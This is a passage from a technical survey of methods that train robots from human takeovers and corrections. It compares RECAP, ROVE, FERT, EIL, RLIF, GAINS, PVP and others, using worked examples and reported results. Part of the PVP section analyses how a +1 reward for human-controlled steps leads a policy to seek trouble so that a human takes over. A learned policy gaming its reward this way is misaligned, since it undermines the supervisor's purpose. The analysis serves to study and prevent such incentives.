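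The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a slow rescue may still be much better than anything the robot would have done. Overriding the value function also makes practical sense because it was trained on few examples of the awkward states in which takeovers happen. If it wrongly gave most corrections a negative tag, the robot would ignore the data that took the most human effort to collect.

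But the override gives the "positive" tag two meanings. On the robot's steps, it means that progress was faster than usual, while on the human's steps it means only that a human was in control, so a hesitant correction gets the same tag as a quick one. In the jammed-peg example, the threshold gave 40% of the human's pulls a positive tag. If all of them get one, the products become 0.14 and 0.30, and the probability of pulling back rises from 46% to 68%. This helps if the value function had underrated the pulls, but hurts if most of them were clumsy.

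No experiment by Amin and colleagues settles which is more common. They compared RECAP with two other ways of using the same value function: advantage-weighted regression, which weights each step by its advantage instead of tagging it, and a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. RECAP had by far the highest throughput, but this comparison used the T-shirts and shorts, which had no corrections to tag.

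Another experiment tested whether RECAP could remove a single bad habit, folding a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The main text describes this as learning without intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. Either way, Amin and colleagues did not train a comparison model in which the value function tagged the corrections, so the only direct support for the forced tag is their remark that they found it useful.

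Other groups have adopted the rule along with the rest of the method. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (Meituan Robotics Team, 2026) compared three ways of training a two-armed robot to plug in an Ethernet cable. All three started from the same pretrained model and used the same 200 demonstrations and 450 correction episodes.

The team collected the corrections with a procedure it calls Rollback. When the robot is close to failing, the operator stops it, moves it back to an earlier recorded position and takes over from there. Each correction therefore comes with the robot behaviour it replaced.

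The three methods used these pairs differently:

- HG-DAgger copied the demonstrations and the human's segments, provided that the episode ended in success.
- RECAP tagged the human's segments positive, whatever their advantage. Other steps got a positive tag if their advantage was in the top 30%, and no tag otherwise. The value function learned from the replaced segments, but the policy did not, because the team got better results when it trained the policy only on successful attempts.
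- CFG-DAgger, the team's own method, had no value function. It tagged demonstrations and human segments positive and the replaced robot segments negative. At run time, the model makes a prediction under each tag and steers away from the negative one.

CFG-DAgger succeeded in 70% of 30 trials and RECAP in 60%, a difference of only three trials. HG-DAgger also did worse than CFG-DAgger. The progress scores are more informative because they give a third of a point for each of three milestones: grasping the cable, passing it to the other arm and inserting it. CFG-DAgger averaged 0.90 and RECAP 0.67. Combined with the success rates, these averages imply that nearly all of CFG-DAgger's failures came at the final insertion, while RECAP's failed attempts completed only about half a milestone on average.

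Both methods treat every correction as good, so the forced tag cannot explain the difference. They probably differ because only CFG-DAgger showed the policy what to avoid. Preference training goes further by comparing the human's action directly with the robot's.

### Rating the corrections

The forced tag probably does less harm when a person can take over easily. The Meituan robot follows a pair of arms that the operator moves by hand. On a garment-folding task, training on demonstrations alone never produced a successful fold within the time limit, and copying corrections helped considerably. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, reports the opposite for a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. HG-DAgger did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations on both tasks tested, and the robot often hesitated.

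ROVE identifies the start of each takeover as the problem. An operator in a motion-capture system looks through a headset and tries to match the robot's pose before taking control. The match is never perfect, and the operator cannot feel what the robot's hands are touching, so even skilled operators begin by pulling a hand back, continuing to fumble after the near-failure, or getting used to the position. ROVE calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows, when the operator starts to make steady progress.

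ROVE keeps RECAP's positive and negative tags but no longer tags corrections as positive automatically. A correction, like any other step, gets a positive tag only if its advantage is in the top 30%. The tags therefore depend more on the value function, and ROVE changes how that function learns in two ways.

One change adds a penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation stage, on top of the usual penalty of 1 per step. It comes between the robot's mistake and the human's recovery, so neither the mistake nor the fumbling gets credit for the recovery. If the adaptation stage in the peg example were transition 4, the return from transition 3 would drop from −6 to about −500, while the return from transition 5 would stay at −4.

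The other change makes the value function optimistic. An ordinary value function predicts the average outcome from a state, which is low when clumsy attempts dominate the data. ROVE penalises underestimates more than overestimates, in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3. If half the attempts from a state need 10 more steps and half need 30, the average return is −20, but ROVE's estimate is −16. An action then gets a high advantage only if it leads towards one of the better outcomes.

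The value function also trains on 180 videos per task of people doing the job with their own hands. It can use these videos because it rates states, so a person's movements don't have to be matched to robot actions. Half of the videos show failures, which adds more examples of partly finished work.

Over three rounds of attempts and takeovers, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. The team also tested moving the penalty to the start of the takeover, which gives the fumbling some of the credit for the recovery, and success at wiping the whiteboard fell to 50%. The team compares this with the full method's 80%, but the test also used a horizon of 50 steps instead of 16, and that change alone had reduced success to 65%. The timing of the penalty therefore accounts for the remaining 15 points, or three of the 20 trials.

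ROVE had a better average success rate than a version of RECAP that forced positive tags on everything after the adaptation stage. Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to testing the rule. But the two methods also trained their value functions differently, and the team attributes the gap to both differences. HG-DAgger's poor result is better evidence that copying every correction can do harm.

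In *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) weight each chunk of actions by how much closer it brought the robot to success, regardless of who was in control. They measure this progress without training a value function.

Their method treats the recorded states as points on a map. An arrow leads from each state to the next one in the same attempt, with a length equal to the number of steps between them. The method also links states from different attempts if they look alike from all three cameras and the gripper is open or closed in both. A standard shortest-path search, running backwards from the successful endings, then finds the smallest number of steps from each state to success, R(s). Progress is

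p(s) = 1 − R(s) / R_max

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where R_max is close to the largest value of R in the data. For a chunk of N actions, the net progress is Δ = p(s_{t+N}) − p(s_t). The chunk gets a weight of 0 if Δ is too small or if progress dips too far along the way. Otherwise its weight is

w = 1 + β · tanh(γΔ)

within set limits, where β and γ control how large the bonus for progress is and how quickly it grows. A failed attempt can therefore contribute its good stretches, and a clumsy correction gets no weight even if the attempt succeeded.

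Using the shortest path makes this method even more optimistic than ROVE, and the method needs plenty of data. If the map contained only the ten-step log, every transition, including the drift, would count as one step closer to success because the human rescued the attempt. The method can detect the drift only if another attempt passed through a state like s₂ and finished sooner. The map then contains a shorter route from s₂, so moving to s₃ counts as a loss.

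The measure seems to work well when there are enough attempts on the map. Li and colleagues marked 100 places in successful attempts where the robot or the person had gone wrong, and their measure fell noticeably at 92 of them, compared with 69 for the best of four learned progress models. The measure also distinguished all 30 successful attempts from all 30 failed ones, whereas the learned models detected at most 14 of the failures. After a few rounds of training, robots reached 91% success on precise manipulation tasks and improved more consistently than with DAgger or with weighting steps by a learned advantage.

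### Learning from the robots' own successes

In the fleet study, Yu and colleagues stopped collecting corrections once HG-DAgger had produced a reasonable policy. After that, people only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The robots pooled their successful attempts across the fleet and imitated them.

Their method, FERT, uses failures to decide which successes to copy most. It takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before a failed attempt ended and searches for the most similar stretches in successful attempts. The ten best matches, extended by a second on either side, become more likely to appear in training. Each chunk of actions has a priority w, which changes after every search:

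w ← 0.88 · w + overlap

The overlap is the fraction of the chunk that lies inside a matching stretch. The robot therefore practises the steps it has recently been getting wrong, using examples of robots doing them correctly.

On a phone-packaging task that takes two to three minutes, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots. Success depended heavily on which examples the robot copied. In a test with 16 robots, FERT reached 86.7%, but copying successes at random lowered the rate to 64.2%, well below where it started.

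The researchers also trained a version of RECAP from the same starting policies, using demonstrations, new attempts and new corrections. This version tagged all corrections as positive. They tested every policy in 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Task | Starting policy | RECAP | FERT, largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 98.3% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Clothes folding | 85.8% | 91.7% | 98.3% |
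| Phone charging | 60.0% | 82.5% | 97.5% |
| Stool assembly | 81.7% | 85.0% | 93.3% |
| Phone packaging | 79.2% | 75.0% | 98.3% |

FERT did better than RECAP on every task, by 11.5 percentage points on average, and RECAP finished below its starting point on two of them. RECAP's rule of tagging every human-controlled frame as positive may have contributed. Humans controlled 58.4% of the phone-packaging frames in the data from the earlier HG-DAgger stage, so training with the positive tag would have largely taught the robot to imitate the operators, whose performance varied a lot. When six people did the packaging task by remote control, their success rates ranged from 25% to 95% and averaged 75%. RECAP also scored 75% on this task, probably by coincidence, since it beat the human average on the other four.

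The comparison is not a fair test of RECAP as Amin and colleagues designed it, and it does not isolate the effect of the advantage tag. Yu and colleagues ran only one round of improvement and started from a policy that had not been trained with advantage tags. They also used a separate value function for each task, built by adding a small trained network to a frozen, pretrained image encoder, instead of one value function trained on many tasks. The amount of data differed even more. For phone packaging, RECAP had 458 new attempts in addition to 978 from the HG-DAgger stage, while the 96-robot run produced 9,834.

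FERT lost its lead over RECAP when the fleet was small. On phone packaging, it reached 70.8% with eight robots and 50.8% with four, compared with RECAP's 75.0%. A team with only a few robots may therefore still need people to demonstrate how to recover, since the robots will not have succeeded often enough on their own.

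## Penalising the steps that lead to a takeover

A robot can also learn from a supervisor whose corrections aren't worth copying, as long as the supervisor steps in at the right moments. Luo and colleagues argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid getting into that position. The car can learn more from when the driver braked than from the braking itself, because the timing indicates that the driving just before it was bad.

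Some earlier systems learned only from when people intervened. Luo and colleagues describe a navigation robot, built by Kahn and colleagues in 2020, that learned to predict where a person would stop it and then avoided those situations. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) mentions two systems from 2018 that added a penalty to the reward. In one, people blocked catastrophic actions by a program learning to play Atari games. The other applied the same idea to a drone.

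### Takeovers as constraints on a score

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presents a method, EIL, that learns from the corrections, the timing of takeovers and the periods without takeovers. *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021) describes the method in full.

EIL gives each action in each state a score Q(s, a), and the robot takes the action with the lowest score. Q is a cost here, so a high score is bad. Unlike the critic described earlier, it doesn't estimate future reward. It only has to put acceptable actions below a threshold B and bad ones above it. The log supplies three kinds of constraint:

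- Where the supervisor left the robot alone, its action was good enough: Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- In the last steps before a takeover, the robot's action was bad: Q(s, a) > B.
- During a takeover, the human's action was better than any alternative a′: Q(s, a_human) < Q(s, a′).

No score is likely to satisfy all of these on real data, so EIL minimises the total amount by which they fail:

L = Σ_good max(0, Q(s, a) − B) + Σ_bad max(0, B − Q(s, a)) + λ · Σ_human Σ_a′ max(0, Q(s, a_human) − Q(s, a′))

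Spencer and colleagues set B to 0 and λ to 1. Suppose the drift at transition 3 in the peg example has a score of −0.5. It should be above 0, so it adds 0.5 to the loss. If the approach at transition 1 scores 0.2, it adds 0.2. If the human's action at s₄ scores 0.4 and two alternatives score 0.1 and 0.7, only the first alternative violates the constraint, and it adds 0.3. (A score of exactly B everywhere would also bring the loss to zero without ranking anything, because the loss drops the requirement that the inequalities be strict.)

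The constraints can overlap. EIL can mark the first part of a correction as bad and still require the human's action to score lower than the alternatives. For example, hard braking can be the best action available in a position the car should never have reached. Spencer and colleagues found that they could leave out the bad label on the start of the correction when the driver was skilled. Their rule is therefore narrower than the summary of it in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, in which the bad states last almost until the expert lets go.

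The researchers tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale model car that chose among 64 short paths. The score was a weighted sum of four features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, plus a constant. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad because the car planned 15 steps ahead, so it had usually been heading for the bad position for about that long.

Dropping the first two kinds of constraint turns EIL into HG-DAgger, so comparing them shows the effect of the labels on the robot's own steps. On a sharp right turn, HG-DAgger stopped hitting things after 223 steps of human control, compared with 311 for EIL. But it had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, and it weaved. Its final steering was about 60% jerkier than EIL's, which was close to the human's.

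Spencer and colleagues also prove that, over enough rounds, EIL finds a policy whose loss in the states it visits is close to the lowest that any single score could have achieved over those rounds. This holds even without the third constraint, so a person with only an emergency stop button could train the robot. HG-DAgger has a similar guarantee for copying recoveries, but its loss doesn't reward avoiding situations that require them. EIL's guarantee is about loss measured against the labels, so poor labels still limit what the robot can learn. In a racing game, a simulated expert gave very different scores to positions that looked alike, and both EIL and HG-DAgger stopped improving early.

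### RLIF

EIL needs someone to decide how many steps before a takeover were bad. RLIF penalises only one step and leaves reinforcement learning to work out how far back the mistake goes. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Train the policy by reinforcement learning on all the data collected so far.
2. Run the policy and check at each time t whether the supervisor takes control.
3. If so, store the previous transition, from sₜ₋₁ to sₜ, with a reward of −1.
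4. If not, store that transition with a reward of 0.
5. Add the new transitions to the old ones and start the next round.

The supervisor can stay in control for a few steps, and those transitions also get a reward of 0. There is no task reward. The data mixes human actions with those of older policies, so the learning algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions the current policy did not choose. Luo and colleagues used RLPD, an existing off-policy algorithm, unchanged.

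In the ten-step log, transition 3 gets the only −1, and even the transition in which the peg goes in gets 0. With a discount of 0.9, the values are:

| State | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | −0.729 | −0.81 | −0.9 | −1 | 0 |

At first, the critic also penalises the good approach at transitions 0 and 1 for the drift that follows. Suppose that in a later attempt the robot goes straight from s₂ and the supervisor does not step in. The critic now rates going straight at 0 and drifting at −0.9. Once the policy prefers going straight, the values of s₂, s₁ and s₀ all rise to 0, and only the drift still has a negative value. RLIF can find the start of a mistake in this way without a fixed window, but it needs attempts that went differently.

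The same mechanism lets RLIF do better than the person who corrects it. If a clumsy correction leaves the robot in a position that soon leads to another takeover, the −1 for that takeover also lowers the value of the correction, whereas HG-DAgger would learn to copy it.

This labelling makes learning harder in two ways. The −1 goes to the action before the takeover, while the rejected action at s₄ gets no label, even though it may be what alarmed the supervisor. The labels also stay in the data. If the robot later learns to recover from s₄ by itself, the supervisor no longer has a reason to step in, but the old −1 on transition 3 still discourages the robot from entering s₄.

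### What the bound promises

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. Let V* be the best possible task value from the start of an attempt, and V_exp the value that the expert who makes the corrections would achieve. V_ref is the value of the reference policy, whose critic decides when to take over. Then

V* − V_RLIF ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

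Here δ is the gap in value that the supervisor tolerates, and ε is the share of visited states in which the learned policy's action differs from the expert's or the share in which it differs from the reference policy's, whichever is larger. The corresponding bound for DAgger has V* − V_exp in place of the minimum.

Suppose the best value is 1, the reference policy achieves 0.9 and the expert only 0.3. With δ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 0.1. RLIF then falls short of the best value by at most 0.2, while the bound for DAgger allows a shortfall of 0.8, so with RLIF, good judgement about when to intervene can make up for an expert's poor control of the robot.

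The proof relies on strong assumptions. The supervisor must follow the value-gap rule and be right more than half the time. The learned policy must be optimal under the takeover reward, and neither the expert nor the reference policy may do anything that would justify a takeover. The proof also assumes a stricter supervisor, who compares the learner's action with both the expert's and the reference policy's. The supervisor in the experiments compares it only with the expert's, so a learner could avoid most takeovers by matching a weak expert.

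With continuous actions, two policies almost never choose exactly the same action, so ε is close to 1. In the example, the last term would then be 1, and the bound would give no guarantee. The bound is more useful for explaining why RLIF might work than for predicting how well it will work.

### Results with a good judge

In their 2023 simulations, Luo and colleagues varied the skill of the expert who made the corrections. On the two walking tasks, Walker2d and Hopper, a score of 100 means performance equal to a strong reference expert's. In the pen task, a robot hand turns a pen to a target position, and the score is the success rate.

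| Task | Expert's level | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | about 110% | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| Walker2d | about 70% | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 |
| Walker2d | about 20% | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |
| Hopper | about 15% | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 |
| Pen | about 90% | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 |
| Pen | about 10% | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 |

On Walker2d with a 20% expert, RLIF scored 102.9 and HG-DAgger 11.9. Cloning the ten expert runs that every method started with scored 44.5, so copying such a weak expert's corrections made the policy worse. With a strong expert, copying worked well if the expert was in control often enough. A version of HG-DAgger in which the expert controlled 85% of steps, chosen at random, scored 112.7 on Walker2d, slightly more than RLIF.

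The random takeovers test whether timing matters, because they carry no information about mistakes. With random takeovers by the 20% expert, RLIF's score fell from 102.9 to 19.1. On Hopper it fell only to 75.1, far above the expert's own level. Something other than timing must have helped there, probably the 50 expert runs that RLIF had in its data from the start.

RLIF has an advantage over HG-DAgger in this comparison that the table doesn't show. RLIF's supervisor consulted a good critic to decide when to step in, while HG-DAgger's supervisor stepped in whenever the learner's action differed enough from the expert's. Better timing probably wouldn't have made HG-DAgger work well with a 20% expert, since it would still have copied that expert's actions. But few real supervisors could give RLIF information that good.

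RLIF needs well-timed interventions more than good corrections. Luo and colleagues measured how much its performance depends on the critic by training worse critics. With the 20% expert, RLIF's score fell steeply, as described earlier, and a better expert helped only partly. With the 110% expert, RLIF scored 109, 86 and 79 with the good, mediocre and poor critics, and the runs with the poor critic varied widely. With the 70% expert, the poor critic reduced RLIF's score to 39, lower than HG-DAgger's score with the same expert.

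A person can supply that timing, at least on a short task. Luo and colleagues had an operator supervise a robot arm as it learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, starting from five mediocre demonstrations. After six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes, the arm succeeded in all 20 test trials. On a second task, unfolding a cloth, it reached a 95% success rate after seven rounds. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, so a penalty had to propagate back through at most 50 steps. The operator also knew the method. Teegavarapu and colleagues later had much less success with RLIF under real supervisors.

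### Where the penalty lands

Several other methods keep a task reward and add a penalty for takeovers. They differ in which step they penalise and by how much.

Wu and colleagues penalise the first step under human control. Their driving method, PHIL, uses the reward

r_shaped = r + r_pen · [the human controls step t but not step t − 1]

with r_pen set to −10, the same as for a collision. They reason that the human's later actions lead to acceptable states, which the penalty should spare. But the penalised transition contains the human's action and not the robot's, so the critic learns to give a low rating to the very action that began the rescue. The policy is partly protected from this, because PHIL trains it to copy the human on those steps and ignores the critic there.

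The low rating could still make the first step of a rescue appear less often in training, because PHIL replays a correction more often if the critic rates the human's action above the policy's. Wu and colleagues found that removing the penalty made PHIL worse, though the replay rule contributed more to its final performance. They ran these comparisons with a model of a human driver and fixed rules for when it took over, so the results provide little evidence about how the penalty would work when real drivers decide when to take over.

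Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues spread the penalty over several of the robot's own steps. In *Res-HIL* (2026), they start with a policy trained on 20 demonstrations, freeze it, and train a second policy that adds a small adjustment to each of its actions. If a takeover follows transition t, the reward i steps further back becomes

r̃ₜ₋ᵢ = rₜ₋ᵢ − λρⁱ, for i = 0, …, I − 1

The paper uses λ = 0.05, ρ = 0.6 and I = 3, so in the peg example transitions 3, 2 and 1 lose 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018. The penalty is smaller for earlier steps because it is less certain that they contributed to the takeover. Only the first K = 2 takeovers in an attempt are penalised, so that the penalties in a bad attempt with many takeovers do not outweigh the reward of 10 for success. A failed attempt incurs a penalty of 2.

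On five tasks with a real arm, including threading a cable around a post and into a socket, Res-HIL succeeded in 88% to 100% of trials. HIL-SERL did about as well on the two peg tasks but never learned the cable tasks. Iavorskaia and colleagues then removed one component at a time on the easiest task:

| Version | Success | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 8 minutes |
| Adjustments do not start at zero | 100% | 16 minutes |
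| No takeover penalty | 92% | stopped at 30 minutes |
| No copying of human actions | 20% | stopped at 30 minutes |

The penalty made learning much faster, which is surprising given how small it is. Early in training, the robot has seen few successes and the critic has little else to distinguish actions. The penalty for failed attempts is in the same part of the method, so if the researchers removed it too, it may explain some of the difference. Copying the corrections mattered far more than the penalty, so these results don't support the idea that timing can replace good corrections.

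### Late and inconsistent timing

A fixed window works only if the time between the mistake and the takeover is consistent. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 videos of robot failures. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would step in. For both, more than half of the takeovers differed in timing by over a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. On the robot that learned to insert a peg with RLIF, a third of a second is about three steps, so a penalty on one step would often miss the mistake.

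One response is to assume that people take over late and treat the takeover as starting earlier. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* does this for a system that controls a car's speed. If a driver overrides the system for 40 metres, the method extends the override to start 20 metres earlier, with a limit of three seconds. It then averages the driver's speed with the system's, since late reactions tend to be too strong. In a driving simulator, 43 people were more satisfied with the adjusted system and intervened less often. The method works because the car drives the same road again, so a robot arm that ends up somewhere new cannot reuse a correction this way.

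Like RLIF, GAINS penalises the last step before the takeover, but it changes the critic. The reward is 10 for success and −1 for a takeover or a safety violation. If supervisors step in at different times, the same action in similar states can lead to different returns, and an ordinary critic learns only their average. The GAINS critic estimates the spread of returns, using two networks that each predict 25 quantiles. The 0.1 quantile, for instance, is the value that the action's return falls below 10% of the time.

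For the quantile τ, let d be the target return minus the prediction. The loss is

loss = |τ − 1[d < 0]| · H(d)

where 1[d < 0] is 1 if the prediction was too high and 0 otherwise. When τ is 0.1, predicting too high costs nine times as much as predicting too low, which pushes the prediction down to the low end of the returns. The function H limits the effect of large errors:

H(d) = d²/2 if |d| ≤ κ, and κ(|d| − κ/2) otherwise

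Researchers usually set κ to 1. Zhang and colleagues set it to 10, the reward for success. If the critic predicts 0 and the robot succeeds, the error of 10 pulls the prediction up ten times as hard as with κ = 1. To keep the critic from overestimating, the method discards the two highest of the 50 predicted values for the next state before it computes the target.

The robot then samples several actions and cautiously takes the one with the highest average return over its lower quantiles, up to a cut-off of 0.5 or 0.7. Suppose action A returns 9 60% of the time and −1 otherwise, while action B always returns 4.5. A has the higher overall average, 5, but it averages only 1 over the worse half of its outcomes, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the robot chooses B.

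On a simulated task in which a robot pushes three boxes to their targets, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time and clearly outperformed RLIF, even though Zhang and colleagues gave RLIF the same rewards. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS passed 90% success within an hour. RLIF did badly with the plug, perhaps because the operator could not see well enough to step in on time.

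These results are better evidence that the method works than that its explanation is right. Taking out the cautious choice of actions lowered success on the box task by 13.4%, and an ordinary critic also did clearly worse. The largest drop, 30.7%, came from returning κ to 1, but κ concerns how quickly information about success spreads rather than takeovers. Zhang and colleagues never varied how consistently supervisors timed their takeovers, so they did not test whether the advantage of GAINS grows as supervisors become less consistent. A wide spread of returns could equally come from uncertainty about whether the attempt will succeed, since success counts ten times as much as a takeover.

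The comparison may also favour GAINS because of where the corrections came from. In the simulations, people chose when to step in, but trained policies supplied the corrections. The researchers had used GAINS to train those policies for the box task and a rope task, the two tasks on which GAINS had its clearest lead.

The table gives the rewards each method would assign to the ten-step log. It omits PHIL's driving terms and uses the rewards that GAINS uses in simulation.

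| Transition | In control | RLIF | PHIL | Res-HIL | GAINS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | robot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | robot | 0 | 0 | −0.018 | 0 |
| 2 | robot | 0 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 3 | robot | −1 | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| 4 | human | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–8 | human, then robot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | robot | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

### Why the penalty can change the best policy

Wu and colleagues claim that their penalty cannot change which policy is best. Their proof relies on a theorem by Ng and colleagues, under which an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). They give every unacceptable state a potential Φ of r_pen/γ and every other state a potential of 0, and assume that people always take over when the next state would be unacceptable. With a penalty of 1 (r_pen = −1) and a discount γ of 0.9, an unacceptable state has a potential of −1.11. Entering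 it from an acceptable state changes the reward by 0.9 × (−1.11), or −1, which is the intended penalty. Moving between acceptable states leaves the reward unchanged.

The proof leaves out the step on which the robot returns to an acceptable state. On that step the formula gives 0 − (−1.11), a bonus of 1.11, which exactly cancels the earlier penalty after discounting. PHIL never gives that bonus, so its penalty does not have the required form. A second problem is that people take over to keep the robot out of the unacceptable state. If they succeed, the robot never enters it, and the formula gives no penalty. Wu and colleagues concede that their assumption that people judge states consistently rarely holds in practice.

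Without the refund, the penalty can reverse the order of two policies that both complete the task. Suppose one route takes five transitions, another takes nine, and success gives a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9, the short route has a value of 0.66 and the long one 0.43. The short route passes close to a glass, and a nervous supervisor always takes over briefly on the fourth transition, without delaying the robot. A penalty of 0.5 on the third transition lowers the short route's value to 0.25, so the robot learns to take the long one. A refund of 0.56 on the fourth transition would restore the short route's value to 0.66.

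That may be what the supervisor wants, and the penalty is useful if the glass matters and the task reward ignores it. But if the supervisor was merely nervous, the penalty has made the robot slower for no benefit, and the label is the same in both cases.

The size of the penalty determines how often such reversals can happen. In the ten-step log, with each method's own discount, the Res-HIL penalty lowers the return by less than finishing one step later would, so it can change the ranking only of policies that are almost equally good. The GAINS penalty lowers the return by about as much as finishing four steps later would. PHIL's penalty outweighs the reward for success, because the takeover comes before the success and the method discounts it less. If PHIL did not also penalise driving too slowly, a rescued attempt that ends in success would score below one in which the robot never moved.

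The takeover penalty is RLIF's whole objective, so there is no task reward for it to distort. Any behaviour that never leads to a takeover gets the highest possible score, whether or not it completes the task. If the penalty had the safe form, every policy would score the same from a given start and the robot would have nothing to learn from.

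## Scoring the human's action high and the robot's low

RLIF, PHIL, Res-HIL and GAINS give the rejected action no reward. If the log includes that action, the simplest way to use it is to give the human's action a reward of +1 and the rejected action −1. Peng and colleagues explain why that fails.

### A reward for needing help

The −1 is unusable, because a temporal-difference update needs the state that followed the action, and a rejected action has none.

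That leaves the +1, which goes to transitions 4, 5 and 6 in the ten-step log. With γ = 0.9, the return from s₄ is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and the return from s₃ is 0.9 × 2.71 = 2.44. An attempt in which the robot inserts the peg without help has a return of 0. If the human took over at the start and kept control for all ten steps, the return would be 6.51. The robot therefore gets the highest return by getting into trouble early, so that the human takes over, and staying in trouble, so that the human keeps control. Peng and colleagues saw this in a preliminary experiment, where the policy learned nothing useful however much the human helped.

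Adding RLIF's penalty wouldn't fix the scheme, because even with an extra −1 on transition 3, the return from s₃ is still positive, at 1.44. At this discount, the penalty outweighs the bonus only if the takeover lasts a single step.

### Fitting values directly

Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), the method that Peng and colleagues propose instead, labels values and not rewards. Q(s, a) is normally an estimate that the critic works out from rewards. PVP picks the number in advance and trains the critic to output it, which requires no next state. For a step under human control, let a_h be the human's action and a_r the rejected one. The first loss is

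J_PV = E[(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_r) + 1)²]

This covers only the states in which a human was in control. A second loss spreads the values to the rest of the log:

J_TD = E[(Q(s, a) − γ · max_a′ Q̂(s′, a′))²]

Here a is the action the robot executed, whoever chose it, and Q̂ is a copy of the critic that changes slowly to keep training stable. This is the usual temporal-difference loss without the reward. The critic minimises the sum of the two losses, and the policy learns to choose the action with the highest value. Peng and colleagues otherwise used standard algorithms, TD3 for continuous actions and DQN for discrete ones.

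Expanding the squares in the first loss shows its relation to conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for learning from fixed datasets:

(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_r) + 1)² = 2[Q(s, a_r) − Q(s, a_h)] + Q(s, a_h)² + Q(s, a_r)² + 2

The bracketed term is the CQL part. It lowers the value of the robot's action and raises the value of the human's, and on its own it could do so without limit. The two squared terms prevent this. CQL doesn't need them when it has real rewards to anchor its values, but PVP has no such rewards.

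PVP stores steps under human control in one buffer and the learner's own steps in another, and draws half of each training batch from each buffer. Peng and colleagues give the example of a car that has to accelerate from a standstill. The human demonstrates this several times, but each demonstration is short. Without balanced sampling, the learner's own driving data far outnumbers the demonstrations, and the learner loses the ability to set off.

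PVP labels every action the learner proposes during a takeover as wrong. If the learner already proposes the human's action by transition 6, that action gets both +1 and −1. The loss is then smallest at a value of 0, so the learner gets little credit for being right. PVP also gives the human's action +1 even when that action is poor, so poor demonstrations damage learning.

### Credit for the drift

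Replacing rewards with values still leaves the robot some incentive to need help. If the critic fits the labels in the ten-step log exactly, the best action at s₄ is the human's, with a value of 1, so the temporal-difference loss pulls the value of transition 3 towards 0.9. The table compares the two schemes, assuming that the end of an attempt has a value of 0.

| Transition | In control | Return with a reward of +1 | Value under PVP |
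|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | robot | 1.78 | 0.66 |
| 1 | robot | 1.98 | 0.73 |
| 2 | robot (drift) | 2.20 | 0.81 |
| 3 | robot (drift) | 2.44 | 0.90 |
| 4 | human | 2.71 | 1 (rejected action: −1) |
| 5 | human | 1.90 | 1 (rejected action: −1) |
| 6 | human | 1.00 | 1 (rejected action: −1) |
| 7–9 | robot | 0 | 0 |

The real values would be somewhat lower, because the second loss also applies to the human's steps and pulls their values below 1. The order is still odd, because the drift that made the rescue necessary gets a higher value than the three steps that finished the task.

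Two features of PVP limit this problem. First, value can't build up over a long takeover. With the discount of 0.99 that Peng and colleagues used, a reward of +1 per step would give endless human control a value of 100, whereas PVP's label stays at 1. Second, PVP labels the rejected action −1. If the supervisor steps in as soon as the robot proposes a bad action, that action gets a low value and the robot gains nothing by repeating it.

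The second protection fails when the supervisor is late. In the example, the robot had already drifted before the human reacted, so the drift never gets a −1. A discount of 0.99 also spreads value further back, so a step taken 50 steps before a takeover still receives about 0.6. Neither loss penalizes the robot for the takeover itself. Some later methods stop the bonus from a takeover from spreading to earlier steps.

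How much the drift benefits also depends on the stage of training. With continuous actions, TD3 replaces the maximum in the second loss with the value of the action the current policy would take. Early in training, that action is close to the one the human rejected at s₄, which has a value near −1, so the drift's value is pulled towards −0.9. Once the policy has learned the human's correction, the drift's value is pulled towards a positive number instead. This is partly reasonable, because a robot that can recover from s₄ on its own has less reason to avoid it. But that only justifies a smaller penalty for the drift, and PVP gives it a bonus.

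### PVP's results

Peng and colleagues tested PVP mainly in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates its own road maps. The car had to reach a destination through heavy traffic and scattered obstacles. It trained on 50 scenes, and the researchers then tested it on 50 others without human supervision. In these experiments, real people used a keyboard to supervise all the methods that involve takeovers.

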